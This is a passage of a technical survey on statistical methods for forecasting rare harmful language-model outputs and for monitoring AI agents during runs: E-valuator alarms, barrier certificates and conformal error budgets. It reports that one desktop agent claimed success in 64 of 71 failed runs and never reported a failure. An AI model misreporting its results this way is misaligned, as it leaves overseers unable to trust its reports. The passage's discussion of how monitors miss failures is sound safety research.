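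In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test query by measuring its elicitation probability p, the chance that the model responds with the behaviour in question, instead of recording whether one answer was harmful. A query that the model almost always refuses can still have a p of one in a million, so a test without any failures can show how close the model came to failing.

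They convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of the highest values in large samples, says that under fairly general conditions these values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel pattern, in which each equal increase in the score reduces the share of queries above it by the same factor. For high scores,

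ln(share of queries with a score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where a is negative. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

For example, suppose that one query in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, and if the trend follows a straight line, it halves again with every further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The forecast for the highest p is 10⁻², or 1%, among 10,000 queries, 10% among 100,000, and 32% among a million.

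They tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, mostly by measuring the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In wider tests with 100 to 1,000 evaluation queries and 10,000 to 90,000 deployment queries, 72% of the worst-query forecasts were that close. These forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all scores.

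Small risks add up over many queries, so Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer by combining the probabilities for all the queries.

The forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. This assumption may fail when attackers adapt to the model or users find new uses for it. For the forecasts to hold, the line must also stay straight far beyond the data, and the test must include the kinds of queries that will cause the worst failures.

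*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that risk estimates from 30% of a query collection reliably predicted the worst risks in the other 70%. This is an easy test of extrapolation, because the second group was only a little more than twice as large as the first. The two groups may also have been very similar, because the collection consisted of 309 queries with 25 paraphrases each.

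In a harder test, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*) used real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's answer begins with an offensive word. The forecast probability for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

One possible reason is that the test lacks a rare kind of prompt. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse, a test of a million prompts will probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion prompts in use will include about 100. No forecasting method can make up for this when the common prompts carry little information about the rare ones.

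Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model instead, training it so that its highest scores lie closer to the forecast line. On the toxic prompts, this reduced a small model's squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2. But training against a risk score can make the score less informative. For example, a model trained not to reveal a password in the first word of its reply might reveal it later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this and did not find it.

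They also applied the forecast to whole runs, with an agent that had to reach a goal on a grid while avoiding traps. They scored each layout by how far the agent's expected result fell short of the best possible run. Only about 0.15% of layouts contained many traps, so a test of 96 layouts usually had none, while a deployment of 1,920 had about three. Their training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, but ordinary training to improve the agent's results reduced it just as much.

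### Running the same task again

An agent's chance of failing a particular task is the counterpart of an elicitation probability, and an operator can measure it only by running that task many times. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents based on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They ran each agent five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench.

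Rabanser and colleagues define outcome consistency as the average of (2p̂ − 1)² over all tasks, where p̂ is the share of successful runs on a task. With five runs per task, a task scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed and 0.04 if three do. Across the models, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists average success rates from 16.7% to 80.0% and outcome consistency from 0.55 to 0.87. An overall reliability score, which also covers robustness and the accuracy of stated confidence, ranges from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy improved greatly.

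A consistent agent can still fail often. The agent with the lowest success rate, 16.7%, has a consistency of 0.80 because it mostly fails the same tasks every time. Older consistency figures are not comparable with these. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave a range of 30% to 75% in *New Paper*, a post about an early version of the study, but the formula at that time wrongly scored every task with mixed results as zero.

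The most accurate agent succeeded in 80.0% of runs and had a consistency of 0.85. Since (2p̂ − 1)² equals 1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂), the average of p̂(1 − p̂) is 0.0375. Multiplying by 5/4 to correct for having only five runs gives about 4.7%, the chance that the agent fails a task and then succeeds on the next attempt. A second attempt at the same task therefore succeeds about 23% of the time after a failure (4.7/20) and about 94% of the time after a success.

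Repeated runs of the same task give such similar results that they cannot replace new tasks in the zero-failure calculation. If every task always had the same outcome, five runs on each of 599 tasks would provide only as much evidence as 599 runs. A record with no failures would then support an upper limit of 0.5% on the failure rate, instead of 0.1%. But an operator who plans to repeatedly use an agent for one task needs repeated runs of that task.

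In their post, Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents acting alone in high-stakes settings need success rates of 99.9% to 99.999%. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 2,995 failure-free runs for the lower rate and about 300,000 for the higher. Even a perfect result on all 191 tasks in their study would only show, with the same confidence, that at most about 1.6% of similar tasks fail.

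The agents' own confidence would have been a poor basis for deciding when to ask for help. For most models, keeping only the customer service runs in which the agent was most confident was no better than keeping runs at random.

### When a new version restarts the count

A record of 2,995 failure-free runs applies to one version of an agent. If the developer replaces the model, the record is evidence about the new version only on the assumption that the two versions are alike. Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions in most of its analysis, because smaller groups would give less precise results. It uses a separate safety assessment to decide whether each new release is ready.

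Evidence from earlier versions can shorten a test. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing list post, a researcher whose team reworked the RAND calculation writes that they ask how much confidence test driving adds to what developers already had. Their later work also covers changes to the car or its use. Suppose an agent's failure rate is either 0.1% or practically zero. An operator who considers both equally likely needs 2,943 failure-free runs to be 95% sure that it is practically zero. One who is already 90% sure, because the previous version did well, needs only 747, but this result depends on the initial 90% being justified.

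Developers can also test a new model on old conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI keeps the beginning of a real conversation with an earlier model and has the new model write the next response. For GPT-5 models, the method correctly predicted 92% of the time whether error rates would rise or fall, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that the method becomes less informative as failures get rarer.

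Replaying conversations produces plenty of data about single steps, but an operator needs further assumptions to estimate the failure rate of whole runs from that data. MAKER's predicted success rate for a million steps, for instance, relied on the assumption that votes were independent. For an agent, the replayed situations also result from the old model's actions, and the new model may get into different ones. Complete runs of the new model avoid both problems, but each run provides only one outcome, and the next version may require a new set of runs.

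## Raising an alarm while a run is under way: E-valuator and barrier monitors

An operator who knows that 1% of an agent's runs fail still doesn't know which ones. An alarm during a run would let a person step in, but an alarm that counts errors, such as ToolChain-CRC's, works only if someone recognises each error as it happens. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) instead uses scores from a verifier, a model that rates the run so far after each step. The method turns these scores into a test of whether the run will fail.

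### Comparing two kinds of run

The hypothesis under test is that the run will succeed, so its scores come from the distribution that successful runs produce. The alternative is that they come from the distribution for failing runs. The evidence after t steps is the ratio

M_t = (density of the first t scores among failing runs) / (density of the same scores among successful runs).

Suppose a verifier rates each step independently as good or bad, and bad ratings make up 10% of the ratings in successful runs and 30% in failing runs. A bad rating multiplies the ratio M by 3, and a good one multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. In a successful run the average factor is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (0.7/0.9) = 1, so M is an e-process. By Ville's inequality, M ever reaches 20 in at most 5% of successful runs. Three bad ratings at the start of a run bring M to 27, which is above that threshold.

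Real scores depend on each other, but the ratio is still an e-process if both densities are exact. Averaging the ratio over successful runs cancels the density in the denominator and leaves the density for failing runs, which sums to 1. No other e-process has a higher expected logarithm in failing runs.

In practice nobody knows the densities, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio with a classifier. By Bayes' rule,

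M_t = (chance of failure given the scores / chance of success given the scores) × (share of runs that succeed / share that fail).

For each step, E-valuator trains a simple classifier (logistic regression) that predicts success from the scores so far. The last factor removes the effect of the agent's overall success rate. A ratio of 20 corresponds to an 83% chance of failure for an agent that succeeds in 80% of its runs, and to a 98.8% chance for one that succeeds in only 20%.

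An accurate verifier cannot replace this calculation. In an example from the paper, a verifier correctly gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the rest a 50% chance. Out of 100,000 runs, 495 of the low-rated ones and 500 of the others would succeed. An operator who stops every run with less than a 1% chance of success stops about half of the runs that would have succeeded.

### Calibrating on the highest ratio in each run

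If the densities were known exactly, an alarm at 1/α would need no calibration. But an estimated ratio can grow on average even in successful runs, in which case Ville's inequality no longer applies. Sadhuka and colleagues tried a variant of the 1/α rule with a randomly lowered threshold at the last step, and it exceeded its false alarm limit on four of six datasets. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) found that the plain 1/α rule also raised too many false alarms with the model Mistral 7B at limits of 5% and 10%.

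E-valuator therefore sets its threshold from data. It trains the classifiers on half of the calibration runs. For each successful run in the other half, it records the highest ratio at any step. A run sets off an alarm exactly when its highest ratio exceeds the threshold. As in KnowNo, each run therefore contributes one number, and the steps within a run can depend on each other. The successful runs must be independent draws from the same distribution as future successful runs.

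The threshold is one of the recorded maxima. It has to be high enough that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ over possible calibration sets, at most a share α of future successful runs will exceed it. As with conformal thresholds, even the highest of n maxima is too low with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. This must be no more than δ, so the method needs

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

successful runs. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 10%, Sadhuka and colleagues set α to 9% and δ to 1%. The formula gives 48.8, so at least 49 successful runs are necessary. With exactly 49, the threshold is the highest maximum, and with 100 it is the third highest. An overall limit of 1%, divided in the same way, requires 765. With too few runs, the method never raises an alarm, which satisfies the guarantee but catches nothing.

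Only successful runs count towards this minimum. If an agent succeeds a quarter of the time, it takes about 196 labelled runs to get 49 successful ones, and as many again to train the classifiers. In the experiments, a few hundred labelled runs were enough for good results.

### How many failures the alarms caught

Sadhuka and colleagues tested three agents on three collections of mathematics problems and three of general or medical questions. Two of the agents used tools, and Claude Haiku 3.5 estimated their chance of success after each tool call. The third agent was Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning step by step, and its verifier was a model trained to judge single reasoning steps. The researchers calibrated on 20% of the runs and tested on the rest. The table shows the results on HotpotQA with a false alarm limit of 40%.

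| Alarm rule | Failing runs caught | Successful runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |
| Raw verifier score below 40% | 84% | 60% |
| Estimated ratio, variant of the 1/α rule | 84% | 41% |
| Verifier score, calibrated threshold | 36% | 12% |

The last rule uses the same calibration as E-valuator but applies it to the verifier's scores instead of the ratio. It caught far fewer failures, partly because its false alarm rate was much further below the permitted limit.

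A 40% limit is very loose for an agent that asks a person for help at every alarm. If such an agent failed in 200 of 1,000 runs, these rates would mean 156 justified alarms and 248 false ones, and 44 failing runs would continue without an alarm.

On the MATH dataset, stopping runs at the alarm reduced accuracy from 57% to 49% and used 84% of the original tokens. Skipping 16% of the problems at random would save about as many tokens and give 48% accuracy, so the alarms did little better than chance at this setting. The verifier-based rules needed more than 98% of the tokens for a similar accuracy. On the most favourable dataset, E-valuator kept up to 90% of the original accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

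The verifiers limited how well any rule could work, because they scored a successful run above a failing one only 59% to 70% of the time, depending on the dataset. Schirmer and colleagues set a single calibrated threshold on the score of a newer verifier for mathematics problems. This rule caught about as many failures as the calibrated version of E-valuator and raised the alarm earlier, about halfway through the solution. When they replaced the verifier with the model's own word probabilities, the share of failures caught at a false alarm limit of about 30% fell from over 90% to around half. The choice of verifier thus mattered more than the choice of statistical method.

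### Missed failures

E-valuator limits the share of successful runs that it stops, but not the share of failing runs that it misses, so the run failure rate can be as high as without a monitor. The same is true of *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026), which monitors agents that operate a desktop computer. It adds up signs of trouble, such as repeated changes of approach or unusual screen changes, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold calibrated on successful runs. With a false alarm limit of 10%, it stopped 6.6% of successful runs and caught 42.3% of failures, typically 31 steps before the end. It did poorly on failures that happened quickly and without visible signs of trouble.

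Even so, an alarm that catches fewer than half the failures can be useful if the agent reports almost none. The agent claimed success at the end of 64 of the 71 failed runs that Kumar and colleagues studied, and it never reported a failure. Passing flagged tasks to a stronger planning model raised the number of fully solved tasks from 290 to 305 out of 361.

Sadhuka and colleagues note that swapping the two hypotheses controls missed failures instead. The test then assumes that a run will fail, and clears it only on enough evidence that it will succeed. It mistakenly clears at most a share α of failing runs. Every run that hasn't been cleared counts as failing, so a person has to check it, and early in a run there is little evidence for clearing it.

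This version needs failing runs for calibration, and a reliable agent produces few of them. At the settings above it needs 49 failing runs, and an agent that fails 0.1% of the time would need about 49,000 runs to produce that many. Schirmer and colleagues control missed failures by calibrating their single threshold on failing runs. When they allowed only a few missed failures, the false alarm rate was high, especially with Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems.

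Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, prove limits on false alarms and missed failures at once. Their monitor learns simple rules from past runs, such as combinations of tool errors and repeated failed actions, and then bets on how often the rules apply. The proof assumes that successful runs are exchangeable with one another, as are failing runs, and that leaving out one training run rarely changes the monitor much. On programming tasks from SWE-bench Lite, the monitor stopped 29 of 98 failing runs and 3 of 22 successful ones, which saved 34% of the tokens. The limit on missed failures was weak because the chosen settings could not bring it below about 60%, and the monitor missed 70% of the failing runs.

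### Alarms that come too late

E-valuator's verifier scores a step after the agent has carried it out. To prevent absorbing failures, it would have to score each proposed action before the software executes it.

Some failures are also hard to recognise early. *Last Step Matters* (2026) compares two warning signals for an agent that answers difficult questions by searching the web. Halfway through, the agent's stated confidence was higher in a successful run than in a failing one 56% of the time, barely better than chance. For a second model that monitored the run, the figure was 68%. By the end of the run, when a warning could prevent little, the figures were 93% and 81%.

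The last chance to rescue a robot's run often comes early. *RESCUE* (2026) finds that an alarm at a random time would come too late in about 73% of one robot model's recoverable failures. It also reports that an alarm calibrated to a 5% false alarm rate had a rate of 26.5% in use.

### A bound made in advance

A barrier certificate limits the probability of harm before the run starts. It is a function B that gives every state x of a system a number, under three conditions:

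- B(x) is never negative.
- B(x) is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any safe state, the expected value of B after the next step is no higher than B is now.

The probability that the system ever becomes unsafe is then at most B(x₀), its value in the starting state.

The proof needs only Ville's inequality. If we freeze the run once it becomes unsafe, the ratio B(x_t)/B(x₀) starts at 1, is never negative and does not rise in expectation, so it is an e-process. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 1/B(x₀) is at most B(x₀). Every run that becomes unsafe reaches this level, because B is at least 1 in an unsafe state, so the probability that a run becomes unsafe is also at most B(x₀). If B is at least c in unsafe states, rather than at least 1, the bound is B(x₀)/c, as in *Characterization of Safety in Stochastic Difference Inclusions using Barrier Functions* (2025).

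For example, suppose a robot moves along a line near a cliff. Each step takes it one metre closer to the edge with probability 1/3 and one metre further away with probability 2/3. At a distance of d metres, let B be 1/2^d, which equals 1 at the edge. A step towards the edge doubles B and a step away halves it, so each step multiplies B by 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1 on average. A robot that starts seven metres away has at most a 1/128 chance, or 0.8%, of ever going over the edge.

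This limit holds for a million steps as well as for ten. A union bound would keep growing with the number of steps, but the barrier accounts for the robot's tendency to move away from danger. But the certificate depends on the step probabilities. If the robot moves towards the edge 40% of the time, its true risk is 5.9%, and at 50% it is certain to fall eventually.

*On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) notes that most work on such systems uses a looser condition that lets the expected value of B rise by a small amount c at each step. Over T steps, the bound on risk becomes B(x₀) + cT, so it again grows with the length of the run. With c = 0.00001, 1,000 steps add one percentage point.

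### Testing whether a barrier still holds

For complicated systems, developers often train a neural network to act as the barrier. It may violate the third condition in states missing from the training data, or when the environment changes. In October 2026, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, presented a monitor that tests this condition during a run by betting that B will rise. At each step it multiplies its wealth by

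1 + λ × (change in B),

where it chooses the stake λ before seeing the change. If B does not rise in expectation, neither does the wealth. The stake is at most 1/B, which keeps the wealth from becoming negative. By Ville's inequality, an alarm at 1/α then has a false alarm rate of at most α per run. Unlike E-valuator, the monitor needs no calibration runs for this threshold, because it can observe the changes in B directly.

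If the stake is always 1/B, the wealth equals B(x_t)/B(x₀). Suppose the alarm goes off when the wealth reaches 20. For the robot that starts seven metres from the cliff, this happens two metres from the edge, where B is 32 times its starting value. If the robot starts four metres away, the wealth is only 16 at the edge, so the robot falls without an alarm. Cao and colleagues therefore also use an adaptive stake, which grows after recent rises in B and drops to zero after falls.

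They tested both versions from 1,000 starting states with a false alarm limit of 5%. On a simple system with a provably valid barrier, the highest alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9% for the adaptive stake and 4.8% for the fixed rule. On each of two systems with invalid barriers, the adaptive stake raised alarms in more than 5% of runs from about 80% of starting states. The fixed rule did so from 18% of starting states on one system and 24% on the other.

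An alarm means that the certificate is no longer supported, but it does not predict harm. In one of the two systems with an invalid barrier, about 47% of runs set off an alarm, although none became unsafe. A run can also become unsafe under a valid barrier, which only limits how often this happens.

Cao and colleagues also monitored a robot arm controlled by π0.5, a model that turns images and instructions into movements. They introduced faults such as rotated commands or a force pushing the hand. Without intervention, the arm left its permitted workspace in 46% of 180 faulty runs. Stopping the arm when the monitor raised an alarm reduced this to 22% with the standard threshold, and to 11% with a threshold that was lower early in the run so the monitor could react faster. In some of the remaining 11%, the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had gathered enough evidence. The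 lower threshold also raised the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%, though none occurred in 30 runs without faults.

### Why language agents usually lack a barrier

Proving that B does not rise in expectation requires knowing or bounding the probabilities of the next state. For the robot at the cliff, two numbers are enough. A language agent's state includes its whole transcript and the files, websites and people it deals with, and nobody has a model of how all of these respond. *BarrierSteer* (2026) instead learns a barrier on a language model's internal activations, but does not claim a worst-case guarantee. Its training data cannot cover all possible activations, and activations that look safe can still lead to unsafe text.

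In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) build a simplified model for a limited set of tools. An engineer describes the state with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent can write files or is in a protected directory, and lists the possible results of each tool call. Past logs provide bounds on how likely each result is. A filter then permits only certain calls in each state, always including the option to stop and hand over to a person.

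The risk calculation works backwards from the end of the task. With k steps left, the worst-case risk in state s is

V_k(s) = the highest expected value of V_(k−1) in the next state, over all permitted calls and all probabilities compatible with the logs.

V is 1 in unsafe states and 0 after a safe stop. It acts as a barrier because no permitted call can raise the expected value of V in the next state above its current value. The starting value of V therefore limits the probability of becoming unsafe during the task, with a chosen confidence that the logs were representative. Since the calculation covers every choice the agent could make, the limit stays valid when a developer replaces the model, whereas a record of failure-free runs would have to start again.

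In a file-system test with seven different controllers, six of them based on open language models, the filter allowed no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 runs. A language model could try again after proposing a forbidden call, but the run ended after four refusals in a row. By itself, the absence of unsafe outcomes would show only that their rate per run was below about 0.29%, at 95% confidence.

The engineer's facts must include everything in the history that affects what happens next. If other details can change the probability of an outcome by up to 0.05 percentage points, the limit for a run of 1,000 steps rises by up to 50 percentage points. The method also needs large logs. For 100 combinations of state and call, each with two possible results, Baheri and Wei's formula gives a margin of 6.4 percentage points on each probability at 95% confidence when there are 1,000 recorded results per combination.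 Reducing that margin to 0.1 points takes about 4.1 million results per combination. A call with only one possible result needs no data, so the method is most practical when the filter can block the few calls that might do lasting damage.

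## Keeping the running error rate within budget: Conformal Selective Acting

Some systems answer a stream of separate questions instead of completing a single task, and their operator may have promised that only a small share of the answers will be faulty. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) gives the example of a hospital whose language model answers clinical questions. Under the hospital's contract, at most 5% of the released answers may fail an automatic check of dosages, drug conflicts and guideline citations. The limit applies continuously, so the hospital cannot wait for a quarterly average. The system can release or withhold each answer, and the contract limits its selective risk, which is the error rate among the answers it releases.

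The hospital also retrains the model every week on its own cases, which breaks exchangeability. The model learns from earlier answers that passed the check, so its thousandth answer depends on how the first 999 turned out. Retraining also changes how often answers with a given confidence are faulty. At 90% confidence, the fault rate might rise from 3% to 8% after an update, and a threshold calibrated on the old answers would then let through too many faults.

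### A bet against every threshold

The system generates several answers to each question and uses the share that agree as its confidence. For each of 15 candidate thresholds, it tests the hypothesis that the threshold is unsafe, meaning that at least a share α of the answers it would release are faulty. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) describes this general approach, which treats a setting as too risky until the data show otherwise.

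The evidence is again a bettor's wealth, but here the bettor wins when answers are correct. Each threshold has its own wealth, which starts at 1. A correct answer that the threshold would have released multiplies the wealth by 1 + λα, and a faulty one multiplies it by 1 − λ(1 − α). The system chooses the stake λ before the result is known. Answers that the threshold would have held back leave the wealth unchanged.

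With a 5% budget and a stake of 0.4, a correct answer multiplies the wealth by 1.02 and a faulty one by 0.62. If exactly 5% of the answers are faulty, the average factor is 0.95 × 1.02 + 0.05 × 0.62 = 1, and with more faults it is below 1. The wealth is therefore an e-process as long as the threshold is unsafe. The argument uses only the probability of a fault given everything that has happened so far, so it does not require exchangeability.

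Ville's inequality implies that an unsafe threshold rarely reaches a high wealth. The method divides a permitted error probability δ among the thresholds and certifies a threshold when its wealth reaches 1 divided by its share of δ. With δ = 5% and 15 thresholds, the required wealth is about 490, because the method also reserves part of δ for later restarts. At each round, the system uses the most permissive threshold certified so far. If none has been certified, it releases nothing.

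### The guarantee and its conditions

Let N be the number of answers released so far, and let L = ln(1/δ) + ln ln(eN + e), which grows extremely slowly. With a probability of at least 1 − 2δ, the following holds at all times at once:

faulty share of released answers ≤ α + ν + c₁√(L/N) + c₂L/N.

Here ν is an allowance for drift, and c₁ and c₂ are constants that the theorem does not specify. Some margin above the target rate is unavoidable, because a fault in the first released answer makes the faulty share 100%. If c₁ were 1 and δ were 5%, the square-root term would be about 7 percentage points after 1,000 released answers and 0.7 points after 100,000. So for the first few thousand answers, the theorem does not guarantee anything close to the 5% in the hospital's contract.

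The model and its confidence scores can be updated only between rounds. A stricter threshold must also never be riskier than a more permissive one. Khosravi and Huo calibrate the scores on held-out data to achieve this, but a later update could undo it.

A certified threshold must also remain safe. In the basic version, certificates are permanent, so retraining must never make a safe threshold unsafe. Another version revokes all certificates at fixed times and starts again. It tolerates limited drift between restarts, but each restart uses up about 100 to 400 rounds. In a live test on mathematics problems, the estimated limit of what was safe became stricter three times in eight rounds of training, so the condition for permanent certificates did not hold exactly.

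### Tests with fixed and updated models

Khosravi and Huo first tested the method on eight collections of questions with models that did not change. The faulty share never exceeded the budget in 480 simulated streams. On MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams, the model was wrong 31.5% of the time. With a budget of 20%, the system released 39.4% of the model's answers, and 11.4% of those were faulty. With a budget of 5%, the figure in the hospital's contract, it released no answers on any of the four medical collections.

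They then tested five combinations of model and questions, and after every 100 questions they trained the model further on the answers that had just passed the check. The models generated 10,300 answers in total.

| Questions and model | Budget | Faulty if all are released | Share released | Faulty among released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 40% | 51.2% | 53.3% | 32.2% |
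| US medical exams, Med42-8B | 25% | 28.7% | 52.0% | 19.8% |
| Spanish health exams, Med42-8B | 30% | 28.5% | 90.9% | 27.2% |
| School science, Llama-3.2-3B | 15% | 19.0% | 64.7% | 10.1% |
| US case law, Saul-7B | 35% | 38.3% | 59.7% | 28.5% |

If a person handled every answer the system held back, they would handle 9% to 48% of the questions. The Spanish exams were an easy case because the budget was higher than the model's overall error rate. With budgets of 20% and 25%, the system released none of the Spanish exam answers.

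Khosravi and Huo replayed each set of answers 20 times and recorded no violations. Adaptive conformal inference, an older method that tightens its threshold after faults and loosens it after correct answers, exceeded the budget in all 20 replays for four of the five combinations. As Kotte notes, its update rule keeps the long-run average near the target but gives no guarantee for a finite stretch. A threshold fixed in advance by a stricter calibration method also stayed within budget in every replay, but it usually released fewer answers, for example 14% instead of 52% on the US medical exams.

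These replays are a weaker test of a changing model than they may seem. To get longer streams, Khosravi and Huo reused the recorded answers several times in shuffled order, which mixes answers from early and late versions of the model and removes much of the drift. They also counted violations only after the first 500 released answers. Even after that point, the faulty share in the mathematics test reached 57.7% in at least one replay, against a budget of 40%. This did not count as a violation because it was within the theorem's allowance.

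In a separate test, they arranged the answers of fixed models in 16 unfavourable orders. The system again stayed within budget, but it released nothing in nine of the 16 cases.

### How long certification takes

The waiting time depends on the safety margin η, which is how far the threshold's error rate stays below the budget, averaged over all rounds. Rounds in which the threshold would hold back the answer count as zero. With a 5% budget, a threshold that releases every answer and has a 3% error rate has a margin of 2 percentage points. If it released only half of the answers, with the same error rate among them, the margin would be 1 point.

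For a threshold with error share δ_q, Khosravi and Huo prove that

expected rounds until certification ≤ 4 × (ln(1/δ_q) + 1)/(η − ν)².

With a margin of 2 points, 15 thresholds, δ = 5% and no drift, the bound is 4 × 7.2/0.02², or about 72,000 rounds. A hospital with 100 questions a day might therefore wait almost two years. With a margin of 1 point, the bound is about 288,000 rounds.

The actual wait can be much shorter than this upper bound. For the threshold that releases everything with 3% faults, the method's betting rule would take roughly 14,000 rounds. Khosravi and Huo also prove a lower bound for any test, about 1,300 rounds in this example. They call their method rate-optimal because both bounds grow with the inverse square of the margin, but the bounds can still differ by a large constant factor. Their rule stakes about 0.02 per round in the example, while the best stake would be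 about 0.42.

The cautious stakes delay certification most when the budget is small. With a 5% budget, even a threshold that never releases a faulty answer would need about 2,240 rounds to be certified. In a test with a 40% budget, the first certificate came after 70 rounds on average. An operator can shorten the wait after launch by starting the bets on calibration data beforehand, as Khosravi and Huo did in their experiments, but someone still has to check the answers in that data.

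### Who answers and who checks in the meantime

Until the first certificate, the system holds back every answer, so a person or another system has to handle every case. The theory does not cover how well they do this. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on the use of agents in companies, points out that the share of deferred cases is not enough to judge whether a system is acceptable, because it leaves out what happens to those cases.

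The method also needs a verdict on every answer, including those it holds back, because it cannot certify a more permissive threshold without evidence from held-back answers. If an operator checked only released answers, a system that started without a certificate from calibration data would never release an answer or collect any evidence. Kotte shows that when feedback covers only released answers, no method can guarantee the error rate at all times under arbitrary changes in the data. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) works with partial feedback, but aims to control selective risk only up to a chosen end point.

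If a quick check is available before release, it is simpler to withhold every answer that fails it. In one of the experiments, checking an answer took 59 microseconds, while generating it took 17 seconds. Conformal Selective Acting is more useful when verdicts arrive late, for example from a weekly review, and it remains valid if the system waits for them before updating the bets.

When checking every answer is impractical, the system can check a random sample and give each verdict more weight. Khosravi and Huo tested this on 20 streams. When the system checked one answer in ten instead of all of them, the first certificate took 705 rounds instead of 70, and six streams had violations instead of one.

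In the experiments, a program compared most answers with an answer key. A hospital has no answer key for new questions, so if its automatic check misses a dangerous recommendation, that answer counts as correct.

### Different meanings of "anytime"

Several methods offer guarantees that hold at all times, but they guarantee different things. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) addresses the case where the calibration set keeps growing. With 500 examples and a target error rate of 10%, a randomly drawn calibration set has a 48% chance of producing a conformal threshold whose true error rate exceeds the target. If an operator recalculates the threshold whenever new data arrive, some version will eventually exceed the target.

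The method adds a safety margin that shrinks as data accumulate, so that with a chosen probability no version ever exceeds the target error rate. For a target of 10% at 90% confidence, the formula requires an error rate of at most 5.4% on 500 calibration examples and at most 8.8% on 10,000. A margin that shrinks faster is provably certain to fail at some point. The examples must be independent draws from one source, and the method does not cover a model that changes as it learns.

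*Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro, 2024) applies the idea to a stream of independent cases in which the system chooses which labels to buy. The method starts with the most cautious threshold and relaxes it as evidence accumulates, while keeping the share of cases labelled within a budget (30% in the experiments). Like Khosravi and Huo's method, it runs a bet for every threshold, but it limits the error rate over all cases instead of only those the system acts on. When Khosravi and Huo adapted it to a simulated stream with a 10% target, faulty releases made up 4.2% of all cases but 14.7% of the released answers.

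In an audit, an "anytime" guarantee can mean that the auditor may look at the results repeatedly and stop whenever they seem clear. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) gives such a guarantee for an agent's performance on independently drawn tasks, provided nobody updates the agent. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) bounds selective risk over a window of data by dividing an upper limit on the share of cases that are both released and faulty by a lower limit on the share of cases released.

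A guarantee that holds for each update separately can be weaker than one that holds for all updates together. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* considers an agent that keeps learning from its own decisions. Once enough data have accumulated, the paper's method limits the chance that any given version of the agent is too risky. If that chance is 5%, about 50 of 1,000 versions could exceed the permitted risk. The method needs a fallback policy that the operator already knows is safe.

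### Fifty faulty answers in a thousand

A system with a 5% error budget can release 50 faulty decisions in 1,000 without ever exceeding it. If each released decision independently has a 5% chance of being faulty, 64% of tasks that take 20 decisions contain at least one fault, as does practically every run of 1,000 decisions. Keeping the error rate within budget at all times therefore puts no useful limit on the chance that a run contains a fault.

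A much smaller budget could limit that chance in principle, but it would take too long to certify. Keeping the failure rate of 1,000-decision runs to 1% requires a budget of about one error in 100,000 decisions. With 15 thresholds and δ = 5%, even the fastest possible bet would need about 620,000 rounds without a fault before the first release, and Khosravi and Huo's betting rule would need about 62 billion. The theorem's allowance for limited data would also far exceed the budget for a very long time.

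An error rate is a sensible target when errors are small and repairable and the work of fixing them adds up. Suppose an agent sorts invoices into categories and an accountant needs five minutes to correct each mistake. An error rate of 5% then means about 50 corrections per 1,000 invoices, or a little over four hours of work. It matters little which invoices are wrong, and one mistake does not affect the others.

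An error rate is the wrong target for absorbing failures. If an agent sends a large payment to a fraudster, 999 correct payments do not make up for it. An operator could use a running error rate for reversible actions and limit the total risk from irreversible ones over the agent's lifetime. Methods in which the agent asks a mentor aim for such a limit.

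## Asking a mentor so that the total risk stays small

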